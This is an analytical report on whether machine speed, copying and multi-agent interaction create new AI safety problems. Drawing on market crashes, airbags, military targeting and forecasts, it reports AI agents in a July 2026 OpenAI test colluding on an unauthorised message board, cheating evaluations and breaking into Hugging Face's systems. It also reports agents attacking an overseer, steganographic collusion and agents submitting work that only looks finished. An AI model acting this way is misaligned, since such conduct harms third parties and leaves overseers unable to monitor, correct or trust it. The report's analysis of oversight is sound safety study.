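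The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued the company, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco. Knight paid the SEC a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The rule that Knight broke dated from 2010, two years before the accident. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that it requires firms with direct access to the markets to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Regulators had therefore already prescribed the right kind of safeguard, but they first enforced the rule in Knight's case.

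### Price swings too short for anyone to notice

The crash of 2010 lasted long enough for people to watch, but thousands of smaller crashes have been too fast for that. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that markets behave differently on these timescales, not just faster, because people can no longer intervene.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson and colleagues report finding 18,520 cases between 2006 and 2011 in which a US share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. The two cases they show in detail each lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about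 a second to notice something and react.

The sizes of the longer swings fit a power law, as do price movements over hours and days. In a power law, each doubling in size makes a swing rarer by the same factor. The fit broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and sudden rises shorter than about 950. They conclude that only machines set prices during these shorter swings, while people also help to set them during longer ones.

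They explain the change with a model of crowding. $N$ traders watch the last $m$ price movements, each up or down, and choose among $2^{m+1}$ strategies for responding. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they look at only a short history. With $m = 3$ there are just 16 strategies. If 1,000 traders compete, more than 60 share each strategy on average, and those using the same strategy buy or sell together. When strategies outnumber traders, most orders cancel out and the typical price swing grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. In a crowded market it grows in proportion to $N$, so four times as many traders produce swings four times as large instead of twice as large.

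Braun and colleagues doubt that crowding explains most of the swings. They found 5,529 of them in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of these, one large order moved the quoted price by at least half a percent, and in over 40% a single order met the 0.8% threshold. A person could have placed such an order. Whether such an order causes a swing depends on how many offers are waiting at nearby prices. In 2008, Goldman Sachs shares had 124 swings and many gaps in their order book, while Apple shares had nine swings and offers at almost every price.

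Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, which is a weakness in a study of events this short. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used finer data on 100 heavily traded shares per year and also blamed thin trading. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell tended to widen before a swing began, and the biggest price jumps came with small volumes. They counted 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 swings were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when speculators were rushing to buy back shares in certain companies they had bet against.

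The later studies weaken the case for a special kind of machine behaviour, but a 25-millisecond crash, whatever starts it, is still over before anyone can see it and intervene. The damage is usually slight. In Braun and colleagues' data, fewer than 2% of the swings exceeded 5%, so nearly all would have stayed within the narrowest of today's price bands. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* puts the number of such events at about a dozen a day in the US some years later, and notes that many people in the markets had stopped keeping track.

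Traders can lose money in these swings, because fewer than 40% of them reversed completely within the next 100 trades. But a swing usually affects a single share and stops by itself. In terms of the delayed-feedback model, the error doesn't keep growing, so it matters much less that nobody can correct it in time.

### Why airbags and automatic train stops are safe

People trust their lives to some machines that leave them no time to intervene. An airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds to act after a crash begins, while a driver would need about a second to react. Nobody supervises the airbag during the crash, so the human supervision takes place years earlier, when engineers design and test it.

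They could do that because the task is narrow. The controller in a simple system either fires the airbag or doesn't, and engineers understand the trigger well. Hard braking slows a car at roughly the acceleration of gravity, and a serious crash slows it at tens of times that, so a sensor can tell the two apart. Manufacturers can also crash as many cars as they are willing to pay for and compare the results with decades of real accidents. But early airbags killed some children and small adults in minor collisions, and manufacturers responded with gentler inflation and with sensors that detect who is in the seat.

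Japan's earthquake warning system for trains brakes them when it detects an earthquake's first waves. These are fairly weak and travel at about 6.5 kilometres per second, and the more destructive ones follow at about 3.7. At 100 kilometres from the source, the gap is roughly 12 seconds. A person who took ten seconds to interpret the signal would use up most of that, so the braking is automatic. A train at full speed can't stop in 12 seconds, but it will be going more slowly when the shaking arrives. Ten kilometres from the source, the gap is only about a second. Sensors closer to the earthquake can add some time, since their electronic signals travel far faster than the waves.

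An airbag that fires by mistake can injure the driver or cause a crash, unlike a needless train stop, so its trigger has to be more exact than a train's.

The five-second pause in 2010 was much like both systems in that it could do only one thing, it had a measurable trigger, and a false alarm would have done little harm. Knight's router also had a narrow task, but it contained an old function that could do something else, and the SEC found Knight's testing inadequate. A general-purpose AI agent is even less like the airbag, because it can take so many actions in so many situations that its developers can test only a small sample of them.

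### Missile warnings and AI-assisted targeting

People have minutes rather than milliseconds to respond to missiles, but the decision is far harder. Detecting and confirming a launch uses up part of the flight time. If that took three minutes, leaders in Washington would have 27 of their 30 minutes left, and leaders in Delhi would have two of their five. Faster computers could give Delhi at most three more minutes.

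Giving a person a few minutes to check a machine's warning can prevent a disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. He was right, as sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. An automatic response would have been faster and catastrophic. Such a response can't be tested as thoroughly as airbags have been, because there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from.

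In AI-assisted targeting, the pressure comes from the number of decisions people have to make. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) covers the use of Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the US company Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, the Pentagon hadn't released the results of its investigation.

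Palantir disputes the last of these explanations, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

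A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to check each one depends on how many teams shared the work. Working around the clock, a hundred teams could have spent well over two hours on each target, while five would have had about seven minutes. We don't know how many people checked the targets, so we can't tell how rushed they were.

Slower armies have also had outdated intelligence. If the records still showed the school as something else, officers working without AI might have made the same mistake. Speed could have made the mistake more likely by leaving less time to update the records or follow up the warnings. The public evidence doesn't settle how much the software contributed. Neither does Amodei's point about the final decision, given the reports of 20-second approvals.

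### The race to repair PHP

In October 2026, AI sped up both attackers and defenders in computer security. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models (*PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, The Next Web, October 2026).

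Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison quicker. The defenders' job is harder to speed up, because every website's operator has to install the fix and check that nothing else has broken. In this case word of the flaws had also leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would exploit them before websites installed the fix.

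*PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, which gave them time. Like a trading halt, this is unpleasant and costs money, but an organisation can do it quickly and undo it later.

According to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026), five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. The break-ins show that the danger was real, but it is less clear why nothing worse had been reported. Operators may have installed the fixes quickly, or the attack may have been difficult to use on ordinary sites. Some intrusions may also have gone unnoticed, since careful intruders avoid attention.

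### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test runs started on 8 July, according to the safety research group Redwood Research, which investigated with METR. In under a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, roughly eight a minute. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had seen message-board activity in late May. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not connect its agents to it until 20 July.

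Machine speed explains part of this delay. At ten seconds per item, one person would need 28 seven-hour days to read 70,000 messages and files. The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the material, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The intrusion also spread quickly, with its main expansion taking under 13 hours, according to a security adviser quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

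But about eight weeks passed between the first observation and 20 July, and the agents didn't get into Hugging Face's servers until 11 July, more than six weeks in. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Colleagues had seen it in May and could have told them in minutes.

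Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from failures to pass on and interpret what staff had already seen. Knight's 97 emails are a close parallel. In fairness, old warnings look clearer once people know what followed. Staff who watch thousands of agents see many odd events, and most of them lead to nothing. The volume of machine activity can make an important sign harder to recognise, even when each message arrives slowly enough for a person to read.

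Monitoring was also weak. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for about a week. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is plenty of time to stop a test if whoever gets the alert understands it and has the authority to act.

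After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and it later shut down research with the model mainly responsible. It has since extended its monitoring and announced a new procedure for escalating incidents, with clearer rules about who decides. It also plans automated alerts that reach staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident. That would have been soon enough in July, when the intrusion took hours to spread, but far too slow against the intruders mentioned earlier, who moved from one computer to the next within 27 seconds.

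| Case | How fast the machines acted | How long people took | What stopped or limited the harm | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 6 May 2010 | Over 40 contracts sold per second for 13 minutes | Voided some trades the same day; explained the crash in five months | An automatic five-second pause, for the E-mini | Pauses for single shares, then price bands |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Nearly 1,500 orders per second | 45 minutes, after missing 97 emails | The orders ended after 45 minutes; investors rescued the firm | First enforcement of a 2010 rule on automatic controls |
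| Very short price swings | As little as 25 milliseconds | Too short for anyone to react | They end by themselves | Price bands now cap the largest |
| Airbags | 15 to 30 milliseconds | About a second, so too late | Design and testing beforehand | Gentler inflation and seat sensors |
| Train stops in Japan | Braking begins before the strongest shaking | Could use up most of a 12-second warning | Automatic braking | No change needed to the basic method |
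| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Missile flight of about 30 minutes | A few minutes | An officer distrusted the computer | Flight times still limit any decision |
| Targeting in Iran, 2026 | Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Time spent on each target unknown | Nothing stopped the strike on the school | No official findings by 26 November |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | Attacks on decoys within five days of the fixes | Varied from site to site | Fixes and temporary limits on access, probably | Sites lifted the limits |
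| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | About eight messages a minute; main spread in under 13 hours | About eight weeks from first observation to full connection | OpenAI stopped the test runs | More monitoring and a new escalation procedure |

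## Is this a new kind of safety problem or a larger version of an old one?

Speed by itself mostly makes familiar safety problems worse, although past a certain point people can no longer correct a machine while it is running. The problem is more plausibly new when thousands of identical copies share one flaw, or when agents exchange messages that nobody can read.

### Three tests

People who disagree about this often mean different things by "new". Three tests help to separate them:

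- Threshold: is there a point beyond which a safeguard fails however many people work on it? If more staff always help, the problem is one of scale.
- Failure: does something go wrong that doesn't go wrong in slower systems?
- Safeguard: do people need another type of protection, and not just more of what they have?

| | Serial speed | Bandwidth | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes, if harm grows quickly | Only if people can't read the messages | Not for single outputs, but perhaps for interactions |
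| Failure | Hardly | Partly, because errors spread | Not because of speed, but copies share flaws more completely than people do |
| Safeguard | Yes, but mostly of a known type | Yes, for unreadable messages | Yes: varied models and tests of whole groups |

Serial speed has a threshold in the delayed-feedback model, where someone who responds only to the last known error loses control once errors grow too fast for the delay. A hundred people in a control room can't read a warning any faster than one person can. A very fast system may never reach that threshold if its actions are easy to undo.

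Failures that only fast systems have are hard to find. Wiener's bottle factory goes wrong slowly, but its owner reacts even more slowly. Later studies found more ordinary causes for many of the very short price swings that had looked like an exception. Speed does call for another type of safeguard, since automatic limits have to replace human judgement during the event. Engineers have made that change before, with airbags and price bands, although a general-purpose agent is much harder to test than an airbag.

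When AI agents communicate in text, a faster channel produces more text, and a company can hire more people to read it. If the agents exchange internal states, which are lists of numbers, extra readers don't help because nobody can reliably decode the numbers. The format causes this problem, so the same numbers would be just as unreadable if the agents sent them slowly. Developers would need tools to translate the numbers, or a rule that agents must write in words.

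Bandwidth also affects how errors spread. Lawrence points out that each person has to keep their own model of the world because people can't communicate fast enough to share one. An intelligence that shared everything with others would arguably no longer be distinct from them. Slow speech has a safety benefit because colleagues who work things out separately tend to make different mistakes.

Copies of one model lose much of the benefit of having several reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand. Three copies with exactly the same blind spot all miss the same one in ten, so the second and third add nothing. People who trained together can share blind spots too, but less completely. Copies that worked at human speed would have the same weakness.

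Reviewing what the copies produce is mainly a matter of scale, since twice as many agents need twice as many reviewers. The number of possible interactions grows faster, because $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July incident formed about 719,000. If more people are hired to read the messages, each person sees a smaller share of them.

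### Are people simply too slow to take part?

Critch, Yudkowsky and Soares all treat the gap in speed as a danger in itself. By the time people reach a decision, a much faster system may have moved on, making the decision useless. Companies and governments that waited for people to decide would fall behind those that didn't, so people would gradually lose their role in decisions even if nobody planned to exclude them.

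Critch notes that the same gap exists whether one central AI system or a whole economy of them makes the decisions, so the argument doesn't depend on a particular story about how things go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, that a strong lead in only one or two abilities may be enough for a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors to show what a fairly small lead in technology and planning can do. The example is imperfect because epidemics and many local allies also helped the conquistadors.

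Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor accept that people are slow but think it seldom matters. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that most work doesn't require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. For work that does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole. Critch calls speed a large factor in many disaster scenarios, but neither necessary nor sufficient for disaster.

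The reactor example works because engineers know in advance what the fast part has to do. With a general-purpose agent, the fast part may include deciding what to do next. Speed also helps a great deal with work done entirely on computers, including improving AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most areas but wrong about the few that matter most for safety.

The argument that speed creates a new kind of safety problem is stronger for faster systems. It would be very hard to rebut for a general system running at 10,000 times human speed. It is weaker for present agents, because people can still take part at their speed, and the number of agents overwhelms people more than the speed of any one agent does.

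### Does copying matter more than speed?

Hinton thinks digital minds are distinctive because identical copies can pool what they learn. A developer trains a model only once for all its copies, while each human engineer has to be educated separately. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the enormous cost of training can be spread over millions of copies, and they consider groups of agents central to advanced AI for this reason.

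Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system worked for a year at human speed and shared everything they learned. Together they would gain 10,000 years of experience, though much of it might be repetitive. This could be dangerous even if no copy thought faster than a person, because if one found a way past a monitor, all the others might soon know it.

Copying also helps developers control AI systems in ways that no employer can control a thousand employees. A developer can correct a fault in every copy it runs with a single update, and can learn something about the others by testing one.

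Those advantages begin only when somebody finds the fault, which every copy has had from the start. A developer also can't force an update on people who run a downloaded model themselves. A copy that passed a test may behave differently with other instructions and tools. Agents can also learn from one another without sharing weights, as those in the July incident did through messages and files.

Copying fits the three tests for a new kind of problem better than speed does, because human organisations have nothing quite like a thousand identical employees. Hinton's full argument, in which copies continually merge what they learn as they work, still describes training better than it describes current products.

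### Would the right aims make speed harmless?

Another view is that speed only multiplies the effects of whatever a system is trying to do. A surgeon who works twice as fast with the same skill and care helps more patients. On this view, even a system that thought too fast for people to direct needn't be a disaster, as long as its goals matched theirs. The problem would still be alignment, and speed would only make it more important to solve.

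*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, uses a comparison with espionage to argue that an AI system's aims matter. Good passwords and spam filters protect people from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency's own staff may work for the enemy, so it needs loyal employees however good its computer security is. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, thinks that outside controls suit AI systems close to human ability and can gain valuable time, but that they will fail against much more capable ones.

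Even a system with "the right aims" is unlikely to have a perfect record, and speed raises the standard it has to meet. Suppose one action in 10,000 does harm. A person who takes 100 actions a day does harm about once every 100 days. A thousand agents that each take 1,000 actions a day do harm 100 times a day. For the agents to do harm only once every 100 days, the rate would have to fall to one action in 100 million.

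Some harm doesn't come from wrong aims. Knight's router had no aims, and the harm came from an old function that nobody had removed. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users' interests differ. Two purchasing agents could each serve their company faithfully and still bid a scarce part up to a ruinous price before either manager noticed.

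A more radical objection is that people would lose control even to a perfectly aligned superintelligence. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* argues that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought between people and a superintelligence would make such control either impossible or meaningless.

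Speed affects some of the five conditions more than others. People can set goals and limits beforehand, at their own pace. Understanding and overriding a decision are harder because people must do both before it takes effect. A shutdown needs only one command, but somebody has to know when to give it. A well-aligned system could help by explaining itself and waiting before it did anything irreversible. People would then have control only as long as the system cooperated, which is little protection if they have misjudged its aims.

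In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) objects on political grounds. He thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian whether or not the systems are aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. Someone who puts alignment first could reply that a properly aligned system would refuse that kind of power. That requires much more than doing its tasks as intended, because the system would also have to aim to leave important decisions to people, even when they were slow and it was confident that it knew better.

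### Do institutions and the physical world set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", but they compare it to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their framework distinguishes four stages: researchers improve AI methods, people build products with them, others start using those products, and organisations slowly change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in the laboratory may have little immediate effect outside it.

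Electricity is their main example. Factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric power but changed nothing else, and they gained little. It took about 40 years to develop factories laid out around the assembly line, with new ways of training and managing workers. Safety also limits the speed of progress. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because mistakes on a road can kill people.

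In his keynote, Narayanan applies the framework to software engineers. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work to begin with, and the rest includes finding out what customers need and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. He also reports that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably at any of them. A business can use the first kind of agent for the tasks it handles well, but the second needs supervision.

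If change is this gradual, safety engineers have time to adapt methods they already know. Narayanan and Kapoor list several:

- Fail-safes put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong.
- Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a preset limit.
- Least privilege gives it access only to what its task requires.
- Reversible designs let people undo its actions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI system takes. They think that in most cases the reviewer would end up approving actions without really checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they go further and say that controlling AI without alignment doesn't seem especially hard. They also say that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, where it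 can't remove them by improving its own design. The "should be" is a recommendation, and a company in a hurry can ignore it, for example by giving an agent a bank account with no spending limit.

AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a system that predicts sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without going through their institutions. AI companies face even fewer obstacles when they use new models for their own research. The group agrees that progress will be continuous, but suggests it could still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

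Attackers don't have to wait for institutions either, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay. Their case for safety from deliberate misuse therefore depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover. The original essay also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover some of the cases where there is the least time to respond.

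The July incident fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test and Hugging Face had never chosen to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the failures were ordinary, such as weak monitoring and warnings that nobody passed on, and that ordinary methods can fix them.

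Slow institutions can also be part of the danger. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that courts settle questions about AI agents slowly and after the fact, if they settle them at all. California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, alleging that OpenAI had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to a legally responsible person. Software would check the agent's actions against its legal terms as the agent acted, and the agent's authority could end immediately. Slow procedures protect people much better when an AI system has to get through them before it can do harm than when they begin afterwards.

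Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, says that two predictions in the original essay are already wrong or soon will be. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters here because a fast system that needs human help can move only as fast as people agree to help.

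The two camps are closer in their views than their titles suggest. In a joint statement published by Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that its arrival in the next decade would not be normal at all. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. Neither camp thinks anyone has solved alignment, and both want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

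They still disagree about whether other controls would keep working as AI became superhuman. Narayanan's keynote defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break, such as AI beginning to improve itself. With that condition, the framework describes much of how organisations use AI today quite well, but it offers less guidance for a system past that break.

### Can machines supervise machines?

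If people are too slow to supervise fast systems, other fast systems could do it, so that the delay in oversight shrinks as the process speeds up. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI judges to evaluate an agent's actions before it takes them, and simpler, more reliable systems to oversee more capable ones.

People then have to trust the supervisors too. If a monitor has the same blind spot as the agent it watches, it will approve the mistakes it should catch. It might also have an incentive not to report them. Hammond and colleagues warn of collusion in safety schemes that set AI systems against one another, which work only if the checker really tries to catch the other system. In one of their case studies, agents attacked an overseer agent unprompted.

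Monitoring an agent doesn't have to lead to an endless chain of supervisors. People can test a monitor at their own pace, on examples with known answers, before relying on it. The monitor's job is also narrower than the agent's, since it may only have to allow an action, block it or ask a person. People should therefore need less evidence to trust the monitor than to trust the agent.

The airbag comparison is imperfect because a capable agent might look for actions that its monitor wrongly approves, whereas nobody designs a car crash to fool the sensor. Tests with known examples could miss those actions. A monitor simple enough to test thoroughly may also be too limited to evaluate what a more capable agent is doing, while one capable enough to do so may be nearly as hard to trust as the agent itself.

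### What can a group of agents do that one cannot?

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two self-driving cars might both want to avoid a collision but have learned different rules about who gives way.
- Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as with the two purchasing agents.
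- Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people want them to compete. Shops' pricing agents might all learn to keep prices high.

None of these requires a faulty agent, and neither did the crash of May 2010. Small errors can also add up. If ten agents work in sequence, each gets its own step right 95% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, all ten steps will be right only about 60% of the time. A developer who tested the agents one by one could miss this, because each does quite well on its own.

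Groups may also have abilities or goals that none of their members has. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing, which they use to make a point about misuse, helps show how. An attacker who tricks an employee into giving away a password has to find personal details, choose a target, write a convincing email and then use the stolen login. Most of these steps look harmless alone, and a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. If four agents took one step each, a safety check on any single agent might find nothing wrong.

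Agents that collude may also hide it. In steganography, a sender conceals a message inside something that looks innocent, such as by choosing between two equally natural words to signal yes or no. A person could read the whole conversation and see nothing unusual, so keeping messages in plain text doesn't guarantee that people can follow them. Researchers have begun to look for collusion directly. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate, and cites earlier work on language models that hide messages in text or divide up markets among themselves.

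Groups could behave worse than their members long before AI, as cartels and financial panics show. Regulators already know to look at whole markets as well as individual firms. AI adds group members that are exact copies of each other, which may make coordination easier because each copy can predict what the others will do. Speed leaves people less time to notice collusion, but slow agents could collude too.

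Much of Hammond and colleagues' argument is about the future. When they wrote, in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, and developers mostly tested AI systems in isolation. The July incident is a large real-world example, but it doesn't show by itself that the group caused the behaviour, because a single agent with the same task might have tried the same thing. To find out, researchers would have to run the agents alone and together many times and compare how often they attacked.

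## Does preparation depend on knowing when human-level AI will arrive?

Preparation depends less on knowing the date than the arguments about forecasts suggest. As of late 2026, forecasts range from 2027 to 2040 and beyond, and the evidence may not show which is right until it is too late to prepare. Many safeguards take years to build, so whether to start one depends on how likely human-level AI is to arrive before it is finished. The date matters more when people have to choose between quick projects and slow ones.

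### What forecasters expect

Some researchers already count present systems as human-level, so most forecasters now try to predict when AI will reach a more demanding threshold. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

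Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks AI research should suit these systems even better. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, which it can test by experiment. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

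"Well-scoped" matters here because somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth doing. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also accepts, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. The forecast depends on AI research needing those abilities less than most office jobs do.

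Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that software alone will cause an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, better AI systems would get more out of roughly the same chips and data, find further improvements, and continue until AI was enormously more capable. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel puts Erdil's probability that this produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. In the conversation itself, Erdil says 10 to 20% over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the probability above 50% and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. The futurist Ramez Naam is also sceptical of an intelligence explosion in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

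In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly came to a view similar to Kokotajlo's. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to do AI research with no people involved. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is more worried still. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his estimate that, unless developers slow down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

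OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says the company has met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target and not quite a forecast.

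In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median estimate of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% range is three to 100 years.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, without a slowdown | One in three within a year |
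| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | AI research with no people involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over and that doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
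| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Part of the spread comes from the middle column. Erdil appears twice, with a one-in-five chance of something extraordinary before 2029 and a median 11 years after that, and the two are consistent. Ord suspects that many disputes about dates are similar. People who worry about early arrival talk about the next few years because the stakes are high, while more conservative people talk about the years they find most likely, and both can assign the same probabilities.

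Surveys of AI researchers would be a useful check, but the large ones Ord discusses are from 2022 and 2023 and reveal little about what researchers think now. Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Individual answers varied widely, and the expected wait shortened by about 30% between the two surveys.

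### How much AI research can agents already do?

OpenAI's measurements of its own agents are among the most direct evidence about automated research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

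Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

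An agent that succeeds at 46% of its tasks is far from being an automated researcher. If a project required five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected failures, agents would complete all five about 2% of the time, assuming failures are independent. Agents also submit work that looks finished but isn't, so someone has to check it.

The success rate doubled in seven months, but it may not double again, to 92%, by May 2027, because the tasks that agents still fail are presumably the harder ones. The news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026) that OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents were no better. The rate could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers trusted better agents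 with harder work.

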